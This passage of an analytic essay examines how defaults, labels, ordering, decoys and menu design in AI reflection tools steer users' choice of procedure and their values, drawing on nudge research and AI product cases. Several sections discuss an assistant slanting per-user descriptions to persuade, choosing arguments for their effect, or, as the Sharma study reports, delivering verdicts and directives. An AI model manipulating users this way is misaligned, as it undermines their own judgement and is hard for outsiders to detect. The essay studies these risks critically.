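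So a default can have a very large effect on the first decision but a small one on how much people accumulate. Users of an AI product also leave, switch to a competitor and start again. Withdrawing money from a pension shrinks the balance, but if a first session changes a person's values and the change lasts, cancelling the subscription doesn't undo it.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. For a choice that would otherwise split evenly, that corresponds to about 63% of people picking an option when it is the default and 37% when it isn't. Effects varied a great deal and were larger where the default seemed to convey a recommendation or represent the status quo. The finding about recommendations fits the suggestion that an assistant that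 seems expert would have unusually powerful defaults. But it comes from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the apparent expertise.

All such averages depend on which studies get published. A small study can reach statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect, and journals have tended to prefer significant results, so an average of published studies can be much too high even if every researcher reported honestly.

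Researchers disagree about how much publication bias inflates the measured effect of nudges. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of changes in choice architecture and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults, had larger effects than changes to information. They also found signs of publication bias and calculated that, if it were severe, the corrected average could be as low as 0.08. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, reanalysed the same data using many models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Their corrected average was 0.04. For a choice that would otherwise split evenly, an effect of 0.43 is a shift of about 17 percentage points, and 0.04 is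 a shift of less than 2.

We can infer little about a particular default from the corrected figure, because it averages over reminders, labels, rearranged cafeterias and much else. Maier and colleagues stressed that effects varied so much that some nudges could work well even if the average one didn't. But their analysis is a good reason to discount the 0.68 figure, which comes from the same kind of literature.

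The 2020 advance-directive trial, *Effect of Default Options in Advance Directives on Hospital-Free Days*, is less exposed to this problem. It was publicly registered, and its main question was whether the defaults would reduce the time patients spent out of hospital, so its publication depended less on finding a large effect on choices. It still found an effect of 26 points, compared with 34 in the small earlier trial. That modest decline would be expected if the effect is real and the first result was partly luck.

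### Defaults in AI products

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested how people make decisions when an AI model is more or less readily available. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, whom the researchers randomly assigned to four groups. The first group (1,163 people in the final analysis) had no model. The second (1,018) could open a chat with one click. The third (862) had the model in front of them. The fourth (750) had a version that asked questions to encourage reflection and was told not to give answers.

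Each participant answered problems designed to expose well-known biases, along with a moral dilemma. The table shows how much an irrelevant detail changed each group's answers. A smaller number means less bias, except in the moral dilemma, where people can have principled reasons for treating the two cases differently.

| Group | Finished the study | Sunk cost | Outcome bias | Anchoring | Decoy | Moral dilemma |
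|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 94% | 29 points | 32 points | 24,000 | 10 points | 71 points |
| One click away | 83% | 23 | 26 | 10,000 | 18 | 66 |
| Shown | 70% | 16 | 10 | 2,000 | 30 | 67 |
| Shown, prompting reflection | 65% | 24 | 25 | 20,000 | 17 | 56 |

The sunk-cost column shows the increase in the share of people who kept a worse meeting room when they had already paid 300 for it (in pounds or dollars) instead of 30. The outcome-bias column shows the increase in the share who abandoned the more reliable of two routes to the airport after one unlucky trip. The anchoring column shows the change in the typical estimate of daily births in the US when people had seen the number 50,000 instead of 100. The decoy column shows the decrease in the share who chose a cheap magazine subscription when a pointless third option was added. The last column shows the difference between approval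 of diverting a train to save five people and approval of pushing a man in front of it.

Having the model in view reduced three of the biases considerably but made the decoy effect worse. The reflective version reduced the biases less, but it was the only version that clearly narrowed the gap in the moral dilemma, perhaps because it led people to compare the two cases. These differences between two styles of the same model support the idea that the choice of procedure can matter. When people then answered new sunk-cost and decoy questions without the model, BIT found no significant differences between the groups.

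BIT's report doesn't say how many people in the one-click group opened the chat, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the model had the same effect on everyone who used it and that everyone in the "shown" group used it. On outcome bias, the one-click group differed from the group without a model by 6 points and the "shown" group by 22, which suggests that about 27% clicked. The same calculation gives 39% for the decoy and 51% for sunk costs. These estimates are very noisy, but they suggest that having to click once put off at least half the participants.

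People in both "shown" groups had to send the model a message before they could answer, so use was compulsory, which is stronger than a default. The proportion who finished fell from 94% without a model to 65% with the reflective one. The people who stayed may have differed from those who left, and BIT warns that under worst-case assumptions some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse. If a designer preselects a demanding procedure, users might likewise close the app without looking at the other three.

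ChatGPT is a much larger but less controlled case. Until August 2025, users who wanted a reasoning model had to select one from a list. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented automatic routing as a remedy for that hard-to-decipher list. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a quick model for most questions, a deeper one for harder problems, and a program called a router that picks between them in real time.

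Altman reported within days that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the paid Plus plan from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, took the earlier figures, from when users had to ask for a reasoning model, as a sign that few people had ever used the list to move to a stronger model.

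The 17-point increase among subscribers can't all be attributed to the default. GPT-5 was new and heavily advertised, so more people than usual would have tried its features. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power*, reports that OpenAI was also raising the limits on how much reasoning users could request. Altman's figures combine people the router sent to a reasoning model with people who selected one. They also count anyone who used reasoning at least once on a given day, whether or not they preferred it.

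OpenAI has changed this default several times since. It soon brought back manual modes, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports Altman's prediction that "most users will want Auto". In December it removed automatic switching for free users, who could still select reasoning from a menu. In March 2026 it moved the automatic setting for paying users into a configuration menu, and AI Toolbox's *What Changed Again on October 7, 2026*, a third-party guide, dates a further restriction to September. Each change could serve as a test if OpenAI published how many people selected reasoning themselves before and after it.

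These figures are only indirect evidence about reflection. A user who gets a slower model usually still wants a good answer and can see whether the answer helped. Switching from a dialogue to a panel of viewpoints changes what the user is doing. The ChatGPT case is still useful because it involves the same kind of product and the same habit of typing into whatever box appears.

### How large the effect might be

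For first-time users who go on to reflect, a reasonable guess is that preselecting one procedure instead of another would raise the share who pick it by about 25 percentage points, though anything from 10 to 45 would be unsurprising. The middle of that range is close to the result of the larger advance-directive trial, which deserves the most weight because its participants were making a real decision about their own values.

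An effect near the top of the range is plausible if the options are unfamiliar, the descriptions are vague and the assistant appears to have chosen for the user personally. One near the bottom is plausible if published studies overstate the effect of defaults more than they appear to, or if people who seek out a reflection tool have opinions about how to use one. The range assumes that users choose for themselves. An AI agent choosing a procedure on their behalf may respond to the default quite differently.

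The shift should be smaller among users who return after trying several procedures, because they can compare them from experience. It might not shrink at all among those who return having tried only the default. The initial 25-point shift is in which procedure people pick, and the effect on the values they end up with would be smaller.

A company with such a screen could cheaply replace most of this guesswork by preselecting a procedure at random for each user for a few weeks. With 1,000 users for each default, the margin of error on the difference between two defaults would be about 4 percentage points either way. The company could ask the same users some months later whether they had tried anything else.

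## How names, descriptions and order steer the choice of procedure

Suppose the four procedures stay the same, none is preselected, and users must pick one before going on. The designer still has to name each procedure, describe it in a line or two and decide which one goes at the top.

Option A, the dialogue in which the assistant asks probing questions, could accurately be called either "rigorous questioning" or "having your beliefs challenged". The first name emphasizes the quality of the method, so a user may expect careful help with a hard problem and better reasons for what she already thinks. The second emphasizes what will happen to her and suggests that she could lose some of her beliefs. She could not tell from either name that the assistant chooses the questions.

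The two names would probably differ in which people they attract as well as how many. Someone who enjoys arguing may prefer the second, while someone who wants to protect her faith may avoid it. If the second name puts off the people whose values a dialogue would have changed most, the name affects the values users end up with more than the change in A's popularity suggests.

### Different words for the same facts

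Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the classic demonstration that wording can reverse a choice in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option.

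Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 for certain. A reflection tool could also present its record in either way. "Seven in ten users keep their original view" and "three in ten users change their minds" describe the same result, but the second may sound like a warning to a user who cares about her convictions.

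Later studies usually find a smaller effect than the original 50 points. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) cites a replication by 36 research teams that found an effect roughly 53% to 67% of the original size. Gaines's own version asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 about loosening Covid restrictions. The gap between the two wordings was about 5 points, which could have been chance, but most other replications during the pandemic found a clear effect.

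Part of the effect comes from what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" omits the 400 who won't be, whereas the risky option states both of its outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants and found that the usual pattern could grow, disappear or reverse, depending on whether the descriptions gave the good outcome, the bad outcome or both. But *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports a larger experiment with 1,697 people, in which some effect remained among the 477 who chose between fully described options.

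This matters for reflection procedures because a designer can report both the lives saved and the lives lost in one sentence, but a two-line description of an hour-long dialogue has to leave out nearly everything about it. The size of the disease effect is a poor guide to what would happen on the four-option screen, where the descriptions would differ in content as well as wording. A difference of 5 to 20 percentage points in the share of users who pick A under two accurate names seems plausible, but this is only a guess.

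### Position in the list

Elections provide much better evidence on order, because some places decide by lottery which candidate comes first. Since 1975, California has ordered candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet in each statewide election, then rotated the names from one district to the next. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study 473 candidates between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, coming first had no detectable effect on major-party candidates, though it helped minor-party candidates. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, major-party candidates gained one to three percentage points. In nonpartisan races, the gain was two or three points.

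Ho and Imai explain this pattern with a simple model. Reading about each candidate takes effort, so voters work down the list and stop when the next name no longer seems worth it. Order should therefore matter more when the list is long and when voters know little about the candidates. Voters can learn a good deal from a party label with almost no effort, which may be why order made so little difference to major candidates in general elections.

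Studies differ on how being listed first on a ballot affects candidates. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* describes research on California's 1998 general election in which some candidates lost votes by appearing first. But in *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard found that candidates in general gained from the top position in more than 29,000 Californian local elections with random ballot order.

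The effect of order should be small with only four procedures, but most users know less about them than voters know about politicians. A few percentage points is a sensible starting estimate, well below the 25 points suggested for a default. The effect could be larger on a phone that shows only the first two options until the user scrolls. Ho and Imai calculate that order might have changed the winner in up to 12% of the primaries they examined. A small shift can have such a large consequence only when everyone gets the same result, but each user of the four-option screen gets the procedure she picks.

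### "Recommended" and "most popular"

A label can give people a reason to choose a reflection procedure without reading further, as a party name does with a candidate. It can also change what they compare an option with. Tversky and Kahneman recount that when shops wanted to pass on the cost of card payments, the credit-card industry asked for the price difference to be called a "cash discount" instead of a "credit-card surcharge". The prices were the same under either name, but people mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount. On the reflection screen, calling the dialogue "standard" and the briefing "extended" would make the briefing look like extra work, while calling them "quick" and "standard" would make the dialogue look like a shortcut.

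Labeling a procedure "Recommended" implies that somebody has judged the options. The designer might mean that users of this procedure still endorsed their conclusions a year later, that the staff liked it, or that it was the cheapest to run. A user who sees only the badge can't tell which. The earlier finding that defaults work better when they seem to convey advice suggests that the badge would have some effect even with nothing preselected, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

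People don't always do what an adviser recommends, at least when it means giving something up. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial of Save More Tomorrow, a pension programme in which employees could discuss their savings with a financial consultant. Of those who met him, 28% agreed to save more immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% declined any increase. Saving more reduces take-home pay, but picking the recommended way to reflect has no drawback that users can see at the time, so more of them might accept it.

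"Most popular" sounds more factual, but the designer can make it true. In the invented example with two procedures, most users picked whichever one was the default. A company could preselect either one for a month, remove the default and then truthfully label that procedure "most popular". New users would take the label as evidence of what others wanted, though it would largely reflect what the company had preselected.

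### Choosing between descriptions

Better wording can't fully solve the problem, because no short description can convey what an hour of this kind of reflection will be like for a particular user or what it will do to their values. Trying out a procedure also differs from test-driving a car, because the trial is already reflection and may change the values the user would bring to the choice.

The screen could offer a sample from each procedure. For the woman deciding between foreign charities and her ageing parents, the dialogue's sample question might be "What would you want your parents to understand about your decision?" The briefing's sample might give the price of a malaria net. Each sample puts different people at the centre of the decision, her parents or strangers, before she has chosen how to think about either. Carlsmith's altruist has a similar problem with the novel that turns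 its readers into egoists, since she can't decide whether to read it by reading it first.

She would learn more from longer trials, but they would also influence her more. She could try all four procedures for ten minutes each in 24 different orders, and because of path dependence, the order might affect what she wanted by the end. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found after ten-minute conversations had almost vanished one task later, so a preview's influence might fade if she waited before deciding. Most products would have her choose right after the last preview, before its influence could fade.

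Statistics about results raise a different problem, because users could choose a procedure to justify a conclusion they already favour. Suppose the screen showed that the dialogue led more of its users to put family first than the briefing did. That information would be relevant, and hiding it would be hard to defend. But a user who already leaned towards her family could then pick the dialogue because it would probably lead her to that conclusion.

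A designer could reduce the influence of previews by basing them on somebody else's question. The woman might watch each procedure applied to a stranger's decision about moving house, and learn how the dialogue works without hearing anything about parents or malaria. Some influence would remain, because a style of reasoning can carry over to a new topic. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots that reasoned from moral rules affected people's views on policies they hadn't discussed.

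A procedure's name or description may also change the reflection itself, which would make it part of the user's reflection environment. Tversky and Kahneman point out that framing sometimes affects how people experience an outcome, as when a loss feels easier to bear if they think of it as the cost of some benefit. Similarly, a user who signed up to have her beliefs challenged may hear an ordinary question as an attack and defend herself, when she might have heard it as help if the procedure had been called "rigorous questioning".

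### When the assistant explains the options

In a chat product, the assistant may describe the options in conversation, so the user never sees a list. If she says she wants to think about her giving, the assistant tells her how they could go about it. It can describe the dialogue to a doctor as something like taking a patient's history, and to a religious user as a conversation that starts from what she already believes. Unlike a printed description, it can also respond to a user's concerns. If she says she doesn't want anyone to argue her out of her faith, it can reply that she may stop whenever she likes.

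Ludwig and colleagues make a detailed case for this kind of help, although they write about decisions such as pensions and credit cards. They call the choice a person actually makes D(X), where X covers their preferences and circumstances. D*(X) is the choice they would make if they had all the information available at the time, understood it and thought it through. The error is the difference:

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

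An ordinary nudge rests on the assumption that most people err in the same direction, for instance by saving too little. Ludwig and colleagues want AI to act as a "thought partner" that reduces each person's error, whatever its direction. It could explain what the options mean, supply missing information and point out psychological traps. Clearer information helped in New York, where 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. A redesigned form with the time and place near the top cut missed appearances by 7 percentage points. A language model can now rewrite such a form in seconds.

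Unlike the summons, which has a correct reading, a reflection procedure may not have one. D* is what the person would choose after thinking carefully, so applying it here requires knowing how she would think carefully about which way to think. If the dialogue would lead her to prefer dialogues and the briefing would lead her to prefer briefings, she has two candidates for D* and the formula gives no way to choose between them. Ludwig and colleagues say that their standard concerns the outcome of a decision, not the process behind it. That works for choosing a credit card but helps much less when she is choosing the process itself.

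Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, describes a somewhat different list, apparently from an earlier draft, of ways AI could help people understand their own preferences. The AI could urge them to reflect, assist them like a coach, or help them look back on past decisions. Nagaraj supports the project but warns that a system's design can tilt reflection towards whatever the system treats as important.

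Nagaraj's own small test illustrates the risk. He simulated car buyers with two AI agents and biased one towards a luxury car, despite its supposed deeper preference for a practical one. General advice to be practical didn't correct the biased agent, but a reminder to reflect on its values did. The program gave that reminder only to agents that had chosen the luxury car. This was harmless in the simulation, because Nagaraj had decided in advance which choice was the mistake. Among real buyers, someone who truly wanted luxury would have to defend that choice, while someone who had settled for the practical car out of guilt would get no reminder. An assistant that asked "Are you sure?" only when users turned down the dialogue would steer them in the same way, while appearing to encourage reflection.

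Adapting an explanation to the listener can also be kind. The Save More Tomorrow consultant's software usually recommended the largest contribution the plan allowed, and he noticed that average workers disengaged when they heard it. So he first asked how much more they were willing to save, and recommended an increase of at most 5 percentage points unless they volunteered to save more. An assistant might likewise wait to offer a grieving user the demanding panel of simulated viewpoints. But the same skill would let it find the description most likely to persuade each user, whatever the reason for wanting her to agree.

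Users may not notice when this happens, as an experiment by Teng and colleagues suggested. Their chatbot had instructions to persuade and discussed moral cases rather than ways to reflect, so an assistant trying to be fair would probably have less influence.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In some, the model gave definitive verdicts on people in the user's life, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the user what to do about the relationship without helping them work out their own values. Severe cases of each problem studied occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got more approval than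 average. The study was observational and couldn't show that anyone's values had changed. It does suggest that some users like being told what to do, so a company that revised its explanations according to user ratings could end up with an assistant that tells people which procedure to use.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check an assistant's descriptions for slant. A researcher can compare screenshots of two versions of a menu, but an assistant words its descriptions differently for each user. Suppose it mentions that users can stop at any time in 90% of its descriptions of the dialogue and 40% of its descriptions of the briefing. Every conversation might still be accurate, so no user would see anything wrong with her own. Detecting the slant would require comparing many conversations, which usually only the company can do.

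### When wording carries information

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that it can be reasonable to respond to framing, because people choose their words for reasons and a listener can learn something from the choice. Speakers are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, for example. In one experiment, people playing supervisors gave more money to a research team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. In another, people who had to describe such a team were more likely to mention successes if they knew it was a strong one, so the supervisors were responding to a real clue about the team's quality.

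A user who sees a dialogue described as "rigorous questioning" may sensibly infer that the designer thinks highly of it. But that inference depends on why the designer chose those words. If the designer tried twenty names and kept the one that got the most sign-ups, the name is evidence of what attracts people but not of the procedure's quality.

McKenzie and colleagues also argue that a person may have no complete ranking of the options, in which case choosing differently under different descriptions need not be a mistake. In an example adapted from theirs, a user cares between two and three times as much about thinking for herself as about being well informed, and can't be more precise. The dialogue scores 5 on both. The briefing scores 4 on thinking for herself and 7.5 on being well informed.

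- With a weight of 2, the dialogue gets (2 × 5) + 5 = 15 and the briefing gets (2 × 4) + 7.5 = 15.5.
- With a weight of 3, the dialogue gets (3 × 5) + 5 = 20 and the briefing gets (3 × 4) + 7.5 = 19.5.

Her values don't settle whether she should choose the dialogue or the briefing. A description that stresses independence could lead her to choose the dialogue, and one that stresses facts could lead her to choose the briefing, without misleading her. Either way, the person who wrote the description has settled a question she had left open.

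### Would the choice survive the other descriptions?

A designer could test whether wording helps users choose or determines their choice by checking whether they choose the same procedure after seeing other accurate descriptions. Someone who picked "rigorous questioning" would learn that the same procedure is also called "having your beliefs challenged", see new descriptions of the other three, and choose again. Ludwig and colleagues propose a similar check for decisions in general. They would show a small random sample of users new framings and suggestions, and treat an unchanged choice as an imperfect sign that it was well considered.

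People often stand by answers that wording has influenced. McKenzie and colleagues had participants rate ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When the researchers showed the descriptions side by side and pointed out that they were equivalent, only 15% of participants changed their ratings. Those who had rated the two differently tended to think that doing so was slightly reasonable. When a user's choice of procedure does change with the wording, the user may not know which choice to keep. Tversky and Kahneman observed that comparing two frames sometimes makes the better choice obvious, but not in cases like the disease problem.

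Users might also keep their answer because they are reluctant to reverse a decision, as patients in the first advance-directive trial may have been. Random assignment would help to detect this. In an invented example, half the users first see a dialogue described as "rigorous questioning", and 40% of them pick it. The other half first see the same dialogue described as "having your beliefs challenged", and 25% pick it. Everyone then sees both names and chooses again, and the shares become 34% and 31%. The gap between the groups has fallen from 15 points to 3. If the shares had stayed at 40% and 25%, most users would have kept their original choice, but the test would have shown that the first description still affected the group's choices.

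Showing both descriptions also doesn't necessarily cancel their effects. When Gaines's question gave both the lives saved and the deaths, people chose the certain option more often than with either description alone. The test also shouldn't include pressure, because a persistent enough assistant could talk many people out of a well-considered choice, although Ludwig and colleagues include persuasive tactics among the things a stable choice should withstand. Nagaraj adds that their check covers only a short period, and that a person can pass it and still regret the decision decades later.

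The test is most useful for judging how much a user's consent should count. If she picks the dialogue under every accurate description she sees, the designer has a fairly good answer to the complaint that the wording determined her choice. If she picks it as "rigorous questioning" but refuses it as "having your beliefs challenged", accepting it under the first description is weak evidence that she agreed to what the dialogue might do to her values.

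## What is on the menu, and what is fixed inside each option

All four procedures on the example screen use the assistant. The woman deciding between her parents and foreign charities can't pick a long talk with her sister, a week of prayer or a month of volunteering in a care home. The company hasn't forbidden any of these, but it wrote the list, and most users will choose from it.

### Leaving procedures off the list

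Somebody has to leave options off the menu, because reflection involves what *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls an "overwhelming array of options". Suppose a procedure has only six settings: who takes part, how long it lasts, how much information the assistant supplies, what comes first, how hard the assistant pushes back, and when it treats a change of mind as final. If each setting has three possible values, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible procedures.

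Leaving a procedure off the menu influences users' choices more than setting a default does. Users can switch from the default to another listed procedure with one click, but they have to think of an unlisted one themselves, and almost nobody will.

The same weighted average gives the effect on where users end up. Suppose 20% of users would choose a guided conversation with a relative if it were offered, and 80% of those who had it would end up putting family first. The other procedures lead 50% of their users to that view. With the conversation on the menu, the share who put family first is (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 56%. Without it, the share is 50% if those users reach that view at the same rate as everyone else. The company couldn't detect this 6-point difference from its usage data, because the data wouldn't include choices of an option that wasn't offered.

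Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named a similar kind of influence "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They complained that studies of local politics missed it by looking for power only where communities were openly making decisions. Researchers have no losing side to count when an issue never comes to a vote.

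The idea only partly fits a menu, because Bachrach and Baratz define power narrowly. A has power over B only if they disagree about values or about what to do, and B gives way for fear of losing something he values more. If a soldier halts at an armed sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power over him. A company that offers a short menu threatens nobody, and a user who never thought of prayer doesn't disagree with the company about leaving it out. In their terms, the company has influence over her but not power.

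They also warn against reading too much into compliance. If a president sends Congress only the bills it will like, their passage doesn't show that the president controls Congress. Similarly, if a company listed only the procedures its users already wanted, they would choose happily from the menu, but the company would have changed very little. To tell whether a menu restricts people, a researcher would have to ask what they wanted before they saw it.

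*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate covert control from a more general "mobilization of bias", in which the usual way of doing things keeps some issues out. Either could keep an option off the menu. A company might leave out a conversation with a relative because it earns nothing while the user is away from the app. Or its designers might all have studied analytic philosophy and never think of prayer. A rule against self-serving omissions wouldn't help in the second case, but consulting a wider range of people might.

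### Splitting one option into several

The list also affects which of its procedures users choose. Suppose it offers one dialogue, one briefing and one panel, and undecided users pick at random. About 33% of them will pick the dialogue. If the designer splits the dialogue into gentle, probing and tough versions, three of the five options are dialogues, and about 60% of undecided users will pick one.

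Psychologists call this sort of effect partition dependence, meaning that people's choices depend on how the options are grouped. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, attributed it to a tendency to diversify. Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), a review of a plan to repeat some of their studies, illustrates this with a buffet. People tend to take a fairly even amount from each group of dishes, so a guest who groups them as savoury and sweet may fill her plate differently from one who groups them as cooked and uncooked.

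Fox and his co-authors found the effect when people divided money among beneficiaries, planned what to consume over several periods, and chose from menus. It was weaker in people with relevant experience or stronger preferences.

Partition dependence has held up fairly well in replications, though at a smaller size. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the six studies with 607 Americans. The effect fell from 3.54 standard deviations to a still very large 2.12 in the first study, and from 1.34 to 0.43 in the second. The third, about choosing wines, again found partition dependence, but this time expertise didn't reduce it. Zax, Bass and colleagues accept that partition dependence exists but found no clear sign of it in three experiments with 300 participants in total. Those experiments repeated one of the original methods, in which people choose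 candy from several bowls.

This research is hard to apply to the four-option screen because a diner can take a little of everything, while a user picks only one procedure. The 33% and 60% in the example come from many people each picking at random, not from one person dividing a choice evenly among the options.

In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein tested whether a menu's layout affects which single item people choose. They showed 299 people menus of charities, films, books and magazines, and told them that some would receive what they chose. Each menu listed three items from one category on separate lines and three from another category on one shared line. When the animal charities had separate lines and the environmental charities shared one, 85% of people chose an animal charity. When the layout was swapped, 53% did. Across the four menus,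 separate lines raised a category's share by 36 percentage points. Everyone typed out their choice, so choosing an item from the shared line took no extra effort.

If these people had picked one of the four lines at random, a category's share would have risen from 25% with a shared line to 75% with separate ones, a difference of 50 points. The observed effect is a bit over 70% of that. At the same rate, splitting the dialogue would raise its share by about 19 points instead of 27. This estimate may be too high, since little is at stake in choosing a free film. If only the 35% of users who followed the default in the earlier invented example picked at random, the rise would be about 9 points.

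Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked into why grouping affects single choices. Their later studies suggested that people take separate lines as a sign of what others usually choose. Someone who sees three kinds of dialogue may conclude that most people reflect by dialogue, which would be a mistake if the company offered three because variations on a dialogue are cheap to produce. The researchers had also considered whether people pay more attention to items with their own lines. If so, separate lines should make unpleasant options less popular, because dwelling on them puts people off, but the researchers didn't find this.

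### Adding options that few people pick

An extra option can change the result even if hardly anyone wants it. Many theories of choice assume that adding an option z never makes an existing option x more popular:

P(x chosen from {x, y}) ≥ P(x chosen from {x, y, z})

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found violations of this rule. Students chose between products, such as beers, that differed in price and quality. The researchers then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than the other, and more students chose the product that was clearly better than the decoy. On the reflection screen, a briefing with no time to think afterwards could be a decoy that leads more users to choose option B, the briefing with time to think.

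The decoy effect depends heavily on the setting. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it mostly when numbers described the products, and seldom when people saw pictures or tasted samples. Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce it and got only 11 reliable effects. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only if people notice that one option beats the decoy and don't already have a strong preference.

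Users of a reflection tool may well lack a strong preference, but they would struggle to see that one verbal description is better than another in every respect. The decoy effect is therefore likely to be small on a screen with two-line descriptions, and larger on one that lists the minutes, number of sources and satisfaction score for each procedure. AI help may not protect users, since having a model in view made the effect worse in BIT's experiment.

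Simonson found in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) that products gained share when they became the middle choice. This compromise effect doesn't require an inferior option. In a later example by Simonson and Tversky, people split evenly between a basic camera and a better, more expensive one. When a third, much more expensive camera was added, 22% chose the basic model, 57% the middle one and 21% the top one. Among people who chose one of the original two, the middle camera's share rose from 50% to 72%.

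A designer could do the same with session lengths. An hour looks long next to 20 minutes, but moderate once there is a three-hour option. The designer could also add a harsh style of questioning to make a fairly tough one seem reasonable. Simonson found stronger compromise effects among people who expected to justify their choice to others, and someone choosing how to examine her values may well feel she needs a choice she can defend.

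A long enough menu could put people off choosing. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), a shop set out either 24 jams or 6 for tasting. About 3% of the people who stopped at the large display bought some, compared with 30% at the small one. But when Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, the average effect of a larger choice was close to zero, though results varied a lot between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results to explain the variation and found that large menus cause more trouble when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, and they intend to choose rather than browse.

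A long menu of reflection procedures would probably meet all four conditions. If twenty procedures overwhelm a user and one of them is preselected, the easiest response is to press "continue". A company that lengthens its menu to give users more control could therefore lead more of them to take the default.

### Settings inside an option

Two companies could offer the same four procedures under the same names and still run quite different programs. The description of option A specifies that the assistant mainly asks questions, but not what it asks first, how often it disagrees, or how it decides that the conversation is over.

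Gloor lists several judgement calls that anyone setting up a reflection has to make. One is whether other people take part. A person who reflects alone for a long time may get lonely or bored, but company brings its own influences, such as wanting to look good or sympathising with what loved ones value. Another is whether to keep any competition for status. Without it, people might think more honestly, or they might adopt extreme values that they couldn't live by in ordinary life.

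Options also differ in how urgent they make the world's problems feel. In Gloor's mansion the outside world is paused, so there are no poor people to help while the person thinks. He suggests that someone who would have devoted her life to an urgent cause may feel less drawn to it there, and leaves open whether this is good or bad. A chat assistant raises the same issue on a smaller scale. A briefing that began with the number of children who had died of malaria that morning would put the woman in a different frame of mind from one that told her to take as long as she liked.

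Some settings could do unintended damage. Gloor worries about arguments that persuade people by exploiting the way human minds work, and a search for whatever persuades most people might find them. His example, inspired by the Narnia stories, is a sweet so delicious that people would give up their other values for more of it and feel they had been convinced of a candy-based morality. Option C could have this problem if the software chose each panellist's arguments by how many earlier users had changed their minds after reading them. The description "a panel of simulated viewpoints" would be accurate with or without that rule.

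The designer can't avoid these decisions by telling the assistant to be neutral. Gloor says his imaginary adviser must already be committed to some method, because nobody can do philosophy without one.

### The values a user started with or the ones she holds now

Option D, the coach, compares users with the person they say they want to be. But people change their minds about that. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user started with, so it may hold her to an ideal she has outgrown. One that "chases the horizon" follows whatever she says at the moment, and may help her abandon an ideal whenever it becomes inconvenient.

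To see how a hidden setting could decide the matter, suppose a coach records how much priority a user wants to give to strangers, from 0 to 10. She says 8 in the first session and 4 in each of the six monthly sessions that follow. After every session the coach updates its record:

new record = (1 − w) × old record + w × what she says now

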